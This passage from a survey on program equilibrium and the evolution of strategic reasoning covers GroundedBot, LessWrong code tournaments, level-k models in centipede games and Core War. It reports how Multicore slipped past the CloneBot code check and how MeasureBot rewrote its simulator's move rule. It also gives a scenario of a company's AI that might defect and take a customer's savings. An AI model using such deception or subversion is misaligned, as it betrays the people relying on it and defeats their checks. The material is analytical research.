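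Suppose two GroundedBots meet and e is 0.01. Each run in the chain of simulations has a 1 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain is certain to end eventually. The average number of simulations is (1 − e)/e, which is 99 in this case. The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating its opponent. The program that was simulating it copies that move, and so on back to the program playing the real game. Two GroundedBots therefore always cooperate with each other.

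GroundedBot's cooperation does not depend on how the opponent's code is written. Two GroundedBots still cooperate if they are written in different programming languages or use different values of e, but two different versions of CliqueBot do not.

A program that always defects gains a little from GroundedBot. GroundedBot cooperates without running the simulation with probability e, and otherwise simulates the program and copies its defection. The defector therefore earns 3e on average and GroundedBot earns −e, which is 0.03 and −0.01 when e is 0.01.

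More generally, suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p. GroundedBot then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)p, so the opponent earns

3(e + (1 − e)p) − p = 3e + (2 − 3e)p.

If e is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff rises with p, so it does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2. If e is above 2/3, GroundedBot cooperates so often regardless of what the opponent does that defecting gives the opponent a higher payoff. A pair of GroundedBots is therefore a program equilibrium when e is below 2/3.

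The limit of 2/3 matches a condition in the repeated game, where tit-for-tat resists defectors if the chance δ of another round is at least 1/3. Here the chance of another simulation, 1 − e, takes the place of δ. GroundedBot in effect plays tit-for-tat in simulation, cooperating in the first simulated round and then copying the opponent's last move. Oesterheld proved that programs built this way inherit properties of the strategy they imitate, such as how far an opponent can exploit them.

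GroundedBot also inherits tit-for-tat's difficulty in getting started. If a share x of the population are GroundedBots and the rest are defectors, GroundedBots do better when

2x − e(1 − x) > 3ex, which means x > e/(2 − 2e).

GroundedBot's threshold is 1 in 18 when e is 0.1 and 1 in 198 when e is 0.01, the same as for tit-for-tat with δ at 0.9 and 0.99. DupocBot has no such threshold because it never cooperates with a defector. Lowering e from 0.1 to 0.01 brings GroundedBot closer to DupocBot, but lengthens the chain from 9 simulations to 99.

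Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, thought this was wasteful because the two programs simulate each other many times to reach a foregone conclusion. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions, could do most of the work in advance. If it recognised that both programs were GroundedBots, it could draw the length of the chain at random and pass the last move back up the chain without running the simulations. Two GroundedBots cooperate however long the chain is.

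### How GroundedBot treats other cooperators

GroundedBot and the proof-based programs also cooperate with each other. The simplest case is CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. If CIMCIC cooperates, GroundedBot does too, whether or not it simulates CIMCIC. CIMCIC can prove this from GroundedBot's code, so both cooperate. Oesterheld says on AXRP that GroundedBot also cooperates with programs like DupocBot. A population containing both simulating and proof-based programs therefore need not split into groups that cooperate only among themselves, even if different authors wrote the programs without consulting each other.

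GroundedBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, so it is open to the same drift as DupocBot and tit-for-tat. A simulator that exploited CooperateBot would prevent the drift, but Oesterheld gave two reasons why this is harder than it sounds.

One reason not to exploit CooperateBot is that other programs may base their moves on how a program treats it. An author might choose at random between CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. Exploiting a CooperateBot gains 1 point, and losing a TitForTatBot's cooperation loses 2. In a population of these two programs, exploiting CooperateBots therefore raises a program's total score only if there are more than twice as many of them as TitForTatBots.

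The other difficulty is telling which opponents are safe to exploit, meaning that they would still cooperate if the program defected. Running the opponent's code shows only how it responds to the program as it is, and it isn't clear what "a version of me that defects" should mean. The program could test the opponent against DefectBot instead, as PrudentBot does by proof, but that shows only how the opponent treats DefectBot. Oesterheld thought such checks were worth having in a tournament but unsatisfying as a solution.

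### More players and longer memories

GroundedBot can run only one simulation at a time without risking an endless chain. Each run starts 1 − e further runs on average, just under one, so the chain eventually ends. In a three-player game, each program would simulate both of the others. Each run would then start almost two more on average, and simulations would multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues calculate that if e is below one half, the chance that all the simulations finish is at most e/(1 − e), or about 1 per cent when e is 0.01.

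The same limit restricts which past moves a program can use. Pavlov, which repeats a move that scored well and switches otherwise, depends on both players' last moves. A simulating version would have to run both the opponent and itself, so the number of simulations would again grow out of control.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop together. They treat a program's random numbers as an input list. The program finds the first number below e, and the position of that number determines how many imaginary rounds came before. It then runs the other programs, and itself, on the same list with the first entry removed, or the first two, and so on. Since the same number stops every run, the tree of simulations can't grow beyond a fixed depth. Many of the runs are duplicates, and storing their results keeps the average running time finite.

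If the real players also share a list of random numbers, programs that simulate their opponents can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the others could force on it. This is essentially everything Tennenholtz obtained by comparing program texts. If each player draws its own numbers, the programs can sustain only some of these outcomes.

Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14 and leaves any cooperators with nothing. Two pirates who both hire a lawyer can enforce a split of 9 each, whatever the third does, but one lawyer can't stop a thief. If two pirates knew that the third was about to run off, they could both hire lawyers and limit the thief to 9, which is less than he would get by cooperating, so the threat ought to deter theft.

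Suppose the first pirate's program runs off with probability 3/4, depending on its own random numbers, and the other two programs simulate it with different numbers. Each simulation shows a theft at most three quarters of the time, independently of the other simulation and of what the thief really does. Sometimes only one program hires a lawyer, and sometimes both do when there is no theft. The thief averages 10.75 if they respond with lawyers and about 10.66 if they respond by running off too, both more than 10. Cooper and colleagues proved that no set of programs that learn about one another only by simulation can keep all three pirates honest unless the programs share random numbers.

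The two-player donation game escapes this problem. Two GroundedBots always reach the same answer, whatever random numbers each of them draws.

### When simulation has a cost

Simulation takes computing time, and under selection even a small cost matters because it breaks a tie. Suppose GroundedBot loses k in each match for simulating, however long the chain turns out to be, and suppose e is small enough to ignore. The program on the left then earns:

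| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | GroundedBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **GroundedBot** | 2 − k | −k | 2 − k |

In a population of GroundedBots, everyone earns 2 − k, where k is the payoff lost by simulating the opponent. A CooperateBot gets the same cooperation without simulating and earns 2, so it invades. CooperateBots can spread only by luck when k is zero, but any positive k makes selection favour them. Once they are common, defectors invade.

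GroundedBots return less easily. If they make up a share x of a population that is otherwise all defectors, they earn 2x − k and the defectors earn 0. They can grow only if x is above k/2, which is 5 per cent when k is 0.1. The handshakers that had a reasoning charge of 0.1 faced the same threshold.

With all three programs present, GroundedBots do better than CooperateBots when defectors make up more than a share k of the population. This is because simulating the opponent lowers a GroundedBot's payoff by k in every match, but avoids the loss of 1 that a CooperateBot takes against each defector. All three programs earn the same when one third of the population are GroundedBots, a share k are defectors, and the rest are CooperateBots. But this balance is unstable under the replicator equation. From almost any starting mixture, the shares circle around it in ever wider swings until the GroundedBots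 fall below their threshold and everyone defects.

Chance gives a finite population a way back. Consider a Moran process with 100 members and w = 0.1, in which mutations are rare and each program is equally likely to turn into either of the others. These are the probabilities that a single mutant takes over, followed by the share of time in which everyone cooperates:

| | k = 0 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.5 |
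|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot among GroundedBots** | 1% | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| **DefectBot among CooperateBots** | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| **GroundedBot among DefectBots** | 3.5% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| **Time spent cooperating** | 81% | 69% | 25% |

The penalty for simulating reduces cooperation both by speeding up the loss of GroundedBots and by slowing their return. Still, when the penalty is fairly small, a population that simulates cooperates much more than one whose only protection is a signal that anyone can copy, where cooperation was about 26 per cent under the same conditions.

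These figures assume one deduction for simulation per match. If every simulation in the chain instead reduces the payoff by k, two GroundedBots lose k(1 − e)/e each, which is large when e is very small. With k at 0.01, they lose about half the gains from cooperation when e is 0.01. When e is 0.1, they lose less than 5 per cent of those gains, but they lose more to defectors. At this k, GroundedBots can invade defectors most easily when e is about 0.013, where they need a share of about 1.9 per cent of the population. The next section covers a similar trade-off, between depth of reasoning and the computation it uses, for agents that reason about each other.

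### When it is worth paying to look

The share of defectors equals the cost of simulating the opponent, which is an example of a more general rule. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) studied games in which only one player can simulate the other, at a cost. They found that when the simulator simulates only some of the time, the information must be worth exactly what it costs. The simulator would always simulate if the information were worth more, and never if it were worth less.

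The main example is a customer, Alice, who is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, the company takes $150,000, including all her savings. Without simulation, the company would defect so often that Alice would walk away. The company then shares some of the AI's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it and find out what the AI will do.

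In the cooperative equilibrium, the AI defects 7 per cent of the time. Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it without checking. If she trusts it, she loses $100,000 in 7 per cent of cases, so finding out in advance saves her $7,000 on average, exactly the cost of the simulation. The company earns $25,000 by cooperating and the same on average by defecting, because it gets $150,000 the one time in six that Alice doesn't simulate. Alice ends up $16,250 better off than if she had walked away.

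When simulation takes less from Alice's payoff, the company defects less often, but Alice still simulates at a rate of 5/6, because that rate makes the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The balance among the three programs has the same form, with GroundedBots making up one third of the population whatever the value of k, and defectors making up a share equal to k. Kovařík and colleagues looked for equilibria without asking whether selection would reach or maintain them, and selection among these three programs does neither.

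Their simulator also differs from GroundedBot in that it always makes the move that is best for itself given what it has seen. In the donation game that move is to defect, whatever the opponent does, so simulating the opponent would not help it. GroundedBot benefits from simulation because it copies cooperation instead of exploiting it, and because its opponents can find this out by simulating it.

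Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation can make both players better off if it takes few enough resources and the only obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust in the simulated player. In other games, it can harm both. Suppose two people are considering starting a business in which one of them would protect the profits with a password. If the other could learn the password by simulating that person, they could steal the money. The first person would expect this and refuse to start the business.

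Their model also assumes that the simulation is accurate and that the simulated program can't tell it from the real match. The simulation could be inaccurate if the other party supplies fake code or changes the code after sharing it. In practice, a program may also have evidence that is easier to get than a simulation. The programs that language models wrote in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* analysed the opponent's code most in the first round of submissions and much less after that, when they could rely on how earlier rounds had gone.

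### A contest with visible code

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a contest on LessWrong in which programs played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and could read each other's code. Each program met every other program once and had ten seconds to return a move. A program that ran out of time scored as though it had cooperated, but its opponent scored as though that program had defected. The rule was meant to remove any incentive to make a simulating opponent freeze.

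*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored the opponent's code and moved at random. The winner defected about 80 per cent of the time, and the other two were equally likely to cooperate or defect. Several entries were far more complex, and some ran the opponent's code against test programs before deciding.

With so many random moves, a single run did not reliably show which programs were better. The second and third programs used the same strategy but scored two points apart. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader reran the contest 100 times and averaged the scores, the original winner dropped to third and the two coin-tossing programs to sixth and seventh.

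The top two programs in the reruns inspected their opponents but seldom or never used what they learned to establish cooperation. Quinn's entry, which came first, cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators and otherwise waited nine seconds and defected. Quinn expected any opponent that ran the program twice to defect anyway, and hoped the delay would make that opponent run out of time and lose a point. The scoring rule hadn't quite removed the incentive to make opponents time out, because lowering a rival's score helps in a contest.

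The runner-up was meant to cooperate with programs that actually simulated their opponents. Its author expected many such programs and frequent mutual cooperation, but in the original run the runner-up defected against every opponent.

The programs did not reproduce, so weak ones counted as much as strong ones throughout. One entry cooperated with any program whose code contained the word "quine", the term for a program that prints its own code. Selection would soon have removed easy targets like this, and would probably have removed the coin-tossers too. In the donation game, a coin-tosser among GroundedBots earns about 1 point per match, while the GroundedBots earn 2 from each other. Among defectors, a coin-tosser loses half a point per match. Readers complained about the lack of selection at the time, and some predicted that the random programs would do badly over several generations.

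### The Darwin Game

*The Darwin Game* (2020), a contest organised by the LessWrong user lsusr, included reproduction. Each program started with 100 copies, and in every round the simulator paired copies at random for a match of at least 100 turns. On each turn, both programs chose a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program scored its own number; otherwise neither scored. Two programs could do well if one played 2 while the other played 3 and they swapped each turn. A program that always played 3 left its opponent with a choice between 2 points and nothing.

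A program's share of all the points became its share of the next round's pool, with no mutation. Programs could read and run an opponent's code, but the organiser could disqualify any that got stuck in an endless simulation. Two copies of the same program didn't have to play each other, because each automatically received 2.5 points per turn, the most that two equal players can get. The organiser also added a number of deliberately simple programs.

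Several entrants formed an alliance and all submitted CloneBot, which had a common core and a section that each member could write for itself. The clones would cooperate fully with each other and become harsher towards outsiders as the game went on. In round 90 the private sections would take over and the members would compete. To keep out impostors, each clone checked the opponent's code. The common core had to match its own, and every line of the private section had to begin with at least eight spaces, so that the section couldn't interfere with the rest.

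An entrant called Multicore joined the alliance intending to betray it, and spent more than eight hours looking for a way past the check. Multicore found an obscure character that the check treated as the end of a line but the programming language Python did not, and put it in place of the ordinary line breaks after a comment, which is a note that Python ignores. The check still split the rest of the core into separate lines, as it should be, but Python treated it all as part of the comment and ran Multicore's own code instead.

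The clones therefore cooperated fully with Multicore's program, EarlyBirdMimicBot, and it cooperated with them. Unlike the clones, which were hostile to outsiders, it cooperated with willing outsiders, gave way to stubborn attackers in the early rounds, and exploited simple programs. CliqueBot can't be deceived this way because it compares the whole text exactly. The clones left room for private code and tidied up the layout before comparing, so a program could pass their check and still behave differently.

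Simulating opponents turned out to be dangerous for a program called AbstractSpyTreeBot, which ran their code to predict their moves. *The Darwin Game* describes, in its account of the opening rounds, how one opponent, MeasureBot, exploited this. When AbstractSpyTreeBot ran MeasureBot's code, the code searched the computer's memory for the program running it and replaced that program's rule for choosing moves with one that always played 0. MeasureBot could then take all 5 points on every turn. This accounted for only a small part of MeasureBot's early success, because it met AbstractSpyTreeBot in only about 2 per cent of its matches. But it shows how a simulated program can alter the simulator, a possibility that the calculations for GroundedBot leave out.

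Multicore had expected traps, so EarlyBirdMimicBot simulated an opponent only if the opponent's code contained no more than two opening brackets. A program needed those two to define its required functions, which left none for calling anything harmful. If the opponent passed this test, EarlyBirdMimicBot could simulate the next few turns and choose the best sequence of moves. In the end it simulated only the PasswordBots, which two other people had submitted at Multicore's request. The PasswordBots played 3 against everyone except an opponent that opened with 2 twice, and from then on they let that opponent have 3 points a turn while they took 2. One other simple program would have passed the test if its author hadn't added an unnecessary pair of brackets.

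MeasureBot led for the first 20 rounds. EarlyBirdMimicBot overtook it in the next 20, and by round 1,208 it was the only program left, according to the concluding post of *The Darwin Game*. The alliance had collapsed before round 90, so the clones' private sections never ran. Multicore commented that they apparently hadn't needed simulation.

This was a single run, and it could have gone differently. The organiser had already run the game twice with bugs in the software, and the alliance won one of those versions. Entrants also asked what would happen with 101 turns instead of 100, or without the simple programs, but the official run tested neither change. The run shows that a determined entrant can get past a partial check of code, and that simulation can expose a program to attack. It provides little evidence on whether selection favours simulation, because the winner hardly used it.

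The automatic 2.5 points also helped whichever program had the most copies. Once only cooperative programs remain, they earn slightly less from each other than from their own copies. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose BendBot came third, had estimated in *The Darwin Game*, during one of the earlier versions, that two similar programs would each get 247 points instead of 250 in half of their matches, because they took a turn or two to coordinate. With an average of 248.5 against each other and 250 against its own copies, a program with 60 per cent of the pool would have 60.03 per cent after the next round. Its lead would keep growing, though eliminating the other program can take hundreds of rounds.

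Mowshowitz suggested rerunning the game so that copies of the same program had to work out for themselves which one plays 3 first. He thought several programs would then be more likely to survive together. If one program always opens with 2 and another with 3, they cooperate from the first turn, whereas two identical copies would first have to find a way to behave differently.

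## How deeply selected agents reason about others

A program that cannot read or run its opponent's code can still try to predict the opponent by reasoning. The number of steps in this reasoning is the program's reasoning depth. An agent of depth 0 doesn't think about the other player. If Ann assumes that Bob has depth 0 and picks the best reply to what he would do, she has depth 1. If she assumes that he has depth 1 and picks the best reply to that, she has depth 2.

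Economists use level-k models, which classify players by how many steps they reason about others, to explain how people play unfamiliar games. *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009) reports that most people in experiments reason one or two steps and very few reason three or more. Deeper reasoners should be able to outguess shallower ones, so it is puzzling that selection would leave anyone reasoning so few steps.

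To study how deeply agents reason about others, researchers use games in which the best action depends on what the other player is about to do. The donation game is unsuitable because defection earns more whatever the other player does, so predicting that player's move doesn't change the best action.

### The centipede game

In a six-turn centipede game, two players take turns to stop or pass, with three turns each. The pot starts at 0.5 and doubles with every pass. A player who stops takes 80 per cent of the pot and leaves the rest to the other. If nobody stops, the pot doubles a last time and the first player takes the 80 per cent.

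| Game ends at | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Turn 1** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Turn 2** | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Turn 3** | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| **Turn 4** | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| **Turn 5** | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| **Turn 6** | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| **Nobody stops** | 25.6 | 6.4 |

An agent of depth 0 simply aims for its own largest payoff. It never stops when it moves first, and it stops at turn 6 when it moves second.

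An agent of depth 1 assumes that its opponent has depth 0. When it moves first, it expects its opponent to stop at turn 6, which would leave it with 3.2, so it stops at turn 5 and takes 6.4. When it moves second, it expects its opponent never to stop, so it still waits until turn 6.

An agent of depth 2 assumes that its opponent has depth 1. When it moves second, it expects its opponent to stop at turn 5, which would leave it with 1.6, so it stops at turn 4 and takes 3.2. When it moves first, it stops at turn 5, as an agent of depth 1 does.

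Each further step of reasoning makes one of the two stopping points earlier, and at depth 5 the first player stops at turn 1. In game theory, fully rational players should also stop at turn 1, by the same backward reasoning that undermines cooperation in a repeated game with a known last round.

If each agent moves first half the time and nobody makes mistakes, the agent on the left earns on average:

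| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Depth 0** | 8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| **Depth 1** | 9.6 | 4 | 1.2 |
| **Depth 2** | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2 |

An agent that reasons one step deeper than everyone else earns 20 per cent more (9.6 against 8, or 4.8 against 4). Agents at each depth can therefore invade a population one step shallower, until everyone stops at turn 1. The average payoff halves with each invasion, from 8 at the start to 0.25 at the end. But an agent that reasons two steps deeper stops too early. At depth 2 it earns only 4.8 among depth-0 agents, who earn 8 from each other.

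### Selection with errors in reasoning

In *Evolution of a theory of mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) studied a population of 500 agents who could make reasoning errors in a four-turn version of the game. Each agent inherited a reasoning depth from 0 to 4 and a starting belief about the turn at which players stop. It assumed that its opponent had the same starting belief but reasoned one step less. If Ann has depth 2 and a starting belief of turn 3, she reasons that Bob expects her to stop at turn 3, so he will stop at turn 2, so she should stop at turn 1. Any step of her reasoning may be one turn too early or too late, and the next step builds on that mistake.

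Agents spread by imitation. At each update, one agent compares its average payoff with that of another agent chosen at random. The more the other earns, the more likely the first is to copy it. Lenaerts and colleagues chose the error rate and strength of selection that best reproduced an experiment with people. The best-fitting error rate was about 0.19 per step.

At these settings, depth 2 was the most common and depth 4 the rarest. In the six-turn game, which allowed depths up to 6, depths above 3 were rare or absent. The model did not originally penalise agents for thinking. Adding a penalty for each step of reasoning changed the pattern of beliefs only when the penalty was very large.

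Reasoning agents also evolved optimistic starting beliefs, assuming at first that players would wait longer than they really did. Under strong selection, the agent that resisted invasion best had depth 3 and started from the belief that nobody ever stops. Its reasoning led it to stop about halfway through the game. Lenaerts and colleagues compared it with an agent that stops at turn 1 without reasoning. At error rates up to 0.06, the immediate stopper won from any starting mix. Between 0.06 and 0.12, either could win, but the immediate stopper won from more mixes. Above 0.12, the optimistic reasoner won from more mixes.

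These results depend on the exact procedure the agents use to reason. In the main version, an agent brings its planned stop forward only if this would raise its payoff, and otherwise keeps the plan from the step before. Lenaerts and colleagues also tried two procedures without this tendency to keep an earlier plan. At the settings that best fitted the human data, both procedures favoured depths 0 and 1, and strong selection left only agents that stopped at turn 1 without reasoning. So limited depth appeared under all three procedures, but the optimistic reasoner prevailed under strong selection only in the main version.

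### Selection for optimistic errors

In that model all agents made the same kind of mistake. Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, let different kinds compete in the six-turn game, in a population of 100:

- a fully rational agent, which stops at the first opportunity;
- a non-reasoning agent, which is the depth-0 agent described above;
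- an unbiased reasoner, whose errors are equally likely to land on any other turn;
- an optimistic reasoner, whose errors only ever make it stop later;
- a pessimistic reasoner, whose errors only ever make it stop earlier.

Each of the three types of reasoner could have a depth from 1 to 5. Fitting the model to an experiment in Japan gave an error rate of 0.19, and fitting it to an American experiment gave 0.06. At the Japanese rate, strong selection left only optimistic reasoners of depth 1. At the American rate, optimists made up more than 60 per cent of the population, and depth 2 was the most common, at 60 to 68 per cent.

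Optimists do well because stopping too late loses less than stopping too early. Non-reasoners earn 8 from each other. At the exact fitted error rate of 0.186, a depth-1 reasoner among them earns 8.7 if its errors are optimistic, 8.3 if unbiased and 8.1 if pessimistic.

Once optimists are common, non-reasoners gain from the optimists' mistakes. A non-reasoner that moves first never stops, and nearly one time in five its optimistic opponent fails to stop at turn 6, so the non-reasoner receives 25.6. Among depth-1 optimists, a non-reasoner averages 5.5 while the optimists average 5.0. Each type can therefore invade a population of the other, and under the replicator equation the two settle into a stable mixture, which Saponara and colleagues put at about 60 per cent optimists and 40 per cent non-reasoners.

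This seems to conflict with the finding that optimists take over completely. That result comes from a calculation for very rare mutations, which assumes that one program always replaces the other before a new mutant appears, and so excludes lasting mixtures. With more frequent mutations, a population could stay near the 60/40 split.

The fully rational agent never invaded. It earns 0.4 when it moves first and at most 0.8 when it moves second, an average of at most 0.6, while the optimists earn 5.0. Without errors, it would have arrived at the end of a long chain of invasions, each by an agent that reasons one step deeper than the last, but errors break the chain after one or two steps.

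### Why depth stays limited when thinking is free

Each extra step of reasoning is another chance to make a mistake. At an error rate of 0.19 per step, an agent gets through one step without a mistake 81 per cent of the time, three steps 53 per cent and five steps 35 per cent. Saponara and colleagues describe this as an implicit cost of depth.

Other agents' errors also make deep reasoning less useful. Suppose Ann moves second and correctly works out that Bob means to stop at turn 5. She can stop at turn 4 and take 3.2. If she waits and Bob stops as he intended, she gets 1.6, but if he misses his chance she can stop at turn 6 and take 12.8. When Bob misses with probability e, waiting earns her

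1.6(1 − e) + 12.8e = 1.6 + 11.2e,

which is more than 3.2 when e exceeds 1/7, or about 14 per cent. Above that rate, the second step of reasoning leads her to the worse choice even if she carries it out perfectly.

The two error rates in Saponara and colleagues' study lie on either side of this line. At an error rate of 0.062, a depth-2 optimist in a population of depth-1 optimists earns 4.63 and the residents earn 4.28, so depth 2 invades. At 0.186, the depth-2 optimist earns 4.98 and the residents earn 5.02, so depth 2 doesn't invade.

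Ann has reason to wait because the pot doubles. In a version where the pot stays the same size and only the split changes, Lenaerts and colleagues found that agents with little or no reasoning and low expectations did best, and they stopped as early as they could. The length of the game matters for the same reason. Saponara and colleagues found that optimism made no noticeable difference in a four-turn game. Optimists made up more than half the population at error rates from 0.11 to 0.2 in a six-turn game, and from 0.05 to 0.2 in an eight-turn game. In all three games, reasoning of any kind became less common as errors became more frequent.

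### Agents that learn about each other

The agents in the centipede models never find out whom they are playing, but Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, studied agents that meet the same opponent many times and learn from its moves. Their depth-0 agent tracks how often the opponent chooses each action. A depth-1 agent treats the opponent as a depth-0 learner and works out what the opponent currently expects. Agents of depth 2 or more must also infer their opponent's depth, which they always assume is lower than their own.

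Devaine and colleagues simulated every pairing of reasoning depths 0 to 4 in two games and put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In "hide and seek", where one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match, the deeper agent had the higher average payoff in every pairing. Selection removed depth 0 first, then depth 1, and so on until only depth 4 remained. The margin was smaller against much shallower opponents, because a deep agent has more possibilities to tell apart and so predicts less accurately.

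The other game, "battle of the sexes", rewards two players for making the same choice, although each prefers a different one. The population settled at a mixture of depths 1 and 2. Pairs of depth-0 agents failed to coordinate, as did pairs of depth-1 agents, but agents of different depths did well together. The highest payoffs went to depth-1 agents with deeper partners. Two depth-2 agents could also coordinate, because one came to treat its partner as depth 0 while the other treated its partner as depth 1, so they behaved differently.

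When agents played both games, cooperation kept the population mostly at depths 1 and 2 once it made up more than a certain share of interactions. Longer matches lowered the share required. Adding agents that played the game-theoretic equilibrium didn't change these results, and those agents didn't survive at any setting.

### Being right without being smart

An older model, in *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl, 1991), led to a more sceptical conclusion about depth of reasoning. Its population mixes "dumb" players, each of which always takes the same action, with several levels of smart players. Smart players know how common the less smart players are and what they do, and choose only actions that could be a best reply.

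Suppose repeated reasoning of this kind leaves only one sensible action in a game. Dumb players who take any other action die out, but those who happen to take the right one survive because they earn exactly as much as the smart players. Stahl also proved, more generally, that whenever the population's overall behaviour settles down, no level of smartness dies out and none takes over. If smarter players also have higher running costs, selection removes all players above some level of smartness.

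### Why the models disagree

The conclusions range from the deepest agents winning to depth making no difference, and much of the disagreement comes from what happens when a deep agent meets a shallow one. In the centipede models, a depth-2 agent always assumes its opponent is depth 1, so it earns 4.8 against a depth-0 opponent, where a depth-1 agent would earn 9.6. Devaine and colleagues' deeper agents learn to allow for shallow opponents, and Stahl's smart players know about them from the start. Neither of these two models has errors that build up from one step to the next, so extra depth does less harm.

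The depth that selection favours also depends on the type of game, as Mohlin's model shows most directly by keeping the same types of agent and changing only the game. When the aim is to match the other player, all agents above depth 0 choose the same action, so further depth gives them no advantage. In games where each action does best while it is rare, several depths persist together. In games that reward slightly undercutting the other player, selection favours the deepest agents if agents can't tell how deep their opponents are. If deeper agents can recognise shallower ones, shallow agents may survive in some of these games. Mohlin's model also has no penalty for thinking.

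In a short paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Lenaerts and colleagues suggest that differences in how selection works may also play a part. They used a finite population with random imitation, while Stahl used deterministic growth, as did Devaine and colleagues. This difference is probably the smaller factor, since the mixture of optimists and non-reasoners also appears under the replicator equation.

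### What carries over to software

The error rates in the centipede models come from fitting human behaviour, and even for people they depend on the model. Data from the same American study gave 0.19 in one model and 0.06 in the other, although the two fits used games of different lengths. A hand-written program can work through a six-turn game with no errors. The advantage of optimism then disappears, and each depth of reasoning can invade the one below until everyone stops at turn 1, so more reliable reasoning leaves the whole population worse off in this game.

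Language models make a different kind of error. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, at depths up to 10. They designed the games so that each depth calls for a different action, at least up to depth 9. In one game, the correct answers begin 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, so a model can't succeed by subtracting three each time. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models stayed accurate even at high depths. Their mistakes came from taking the wrong number of steps, not from choosing a wrong reply at some step. When the models had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 past moves, accuracy fell sharply.

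For agents like these, the main risk is misjudging the opponent, and in the centipede game that also favours shallow reasoning. An agent that reasons one step too few loses a sixth of what it could have earned (8 instead of 9.6 against depth 0, or 4 instead of 4.8 against depth 1), while an agent that reasons one step too many loses half. If an agent knows only that its opponent has depth 0 or depth 1, it should reason two steps only when it is more than 6/7 sure of depth 1. Selection could therefore keep depth low even among agents that never make reasoning errors.

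Some models may not adjust how deeply they reason about other players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that a model's size set its depth of reasoning, which stayed fixed through a repeated game. The models did not defect in the last round, even when the instructions identified it. These models are small and old, though, and Teo cites a benchmark of 25 others that did defect in the last round.

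Another step of reasoning takes almost no time in a hand-written program, but a language model has to generate more text for it. Even a tiny penalty for computing can matter, as it did for programs that simulate their opponents. Once every program in a centipede population stops at turn 1, one that works this out in five steps behaves just like one with the answer written in, so any penalty for computing lets the simpler program replace the one that reasons.

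That argument assumes the game never changes. If a program might face any of 30 games with two actions each, there are more than a billion possible lists of fixed answers, but a program that reasons doesn't need a list. Stahl considered this objection and still doubted that reasoning would win, because a program could sort games into a few classes and store one answer for each. For games with two actions, he thought it might be enough to recognise when one action is better whatever the other player does.

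## Programs that must copy themselves in shared memory

Most of the programs in this section copy themselves, whereas a simulator did the copying in the contests and models covered so far. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, argued that self-copying frees selection from the designer, because such programs can discover ways of exploiting one another that no designer would have thought to reward.

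### Darwin and Core War

Victor Vyssotsky, Douglas McIlroy and Robert Morris played a game of this kind in 1961. Bell Laboratories' *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971) contains the original rules and the inventors' recollections. Each player wrote a program and placed copies of it in a shared stretch of computer memory, usually 10,000 cells. A program could probe any cell, kill the program it found there, or claim free space and copy itself into it. Each program also had up to 20 protected cells. If an attacker probed one of these, control passed to the program under attack. The game ended when time ran out or only one player's programs were left.

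The smallest program that could probe, kill and reproduce had about 30 instructions. McIlroy wrote a 15-cell program that could probe and kill but not reproduce. A limit of 20 protected cells would have made it invulnerable, so the players lowered the limit. It still won a few rounds, because the other programs were not yet good at searching.

Morris then wrote a program that nobody could beat. When it found the start of another program, it probed a cell a short distance further in. If the probe led to a kill, it used the same distance on its next victim. If it hit a protected cell, it tried a different distance on its next turn. New copies started with a distance that had worked, which became more useful as the enemy it worked against became more common. When players set differently protected versions of Morris's program against one another, the numbers of each version rose and fell in rotation,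 as in rock-paper-scissors.

Programs in Darwin did not mutate and changed only when their authors rewrote them between games, after reading everyone else's code. The same was true of Core War, which A. K. Dewdney introduced in Scientific American in 1984. Two programs written in a simple language, Redcode, share a memory of 8,000 addresses, and a program loses when it reaches an instruction it cannot execute. A later column, *Computer Recreations*, describes the memory as circular, with the last address next to the first. Each program can overwrite the other. Some programs scatter faulty instructions through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some scan for their opponent before attacking.

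Ray doubted that Core War programs could evolve, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. Each of Redcode's roughly ten instructions comes with numbers that specify addresses, and Ray counted about 100 billion possible combinations.

### Parasites in Tierra

Ray therefore designed Tierra, a simulated computer with only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. A program jumps to another piece of code by giving a short pattern, and the system finds the nearest match. The simulation also prevented the evolving programs from spreading through real computers, a danger that a later section considers for AI agents.

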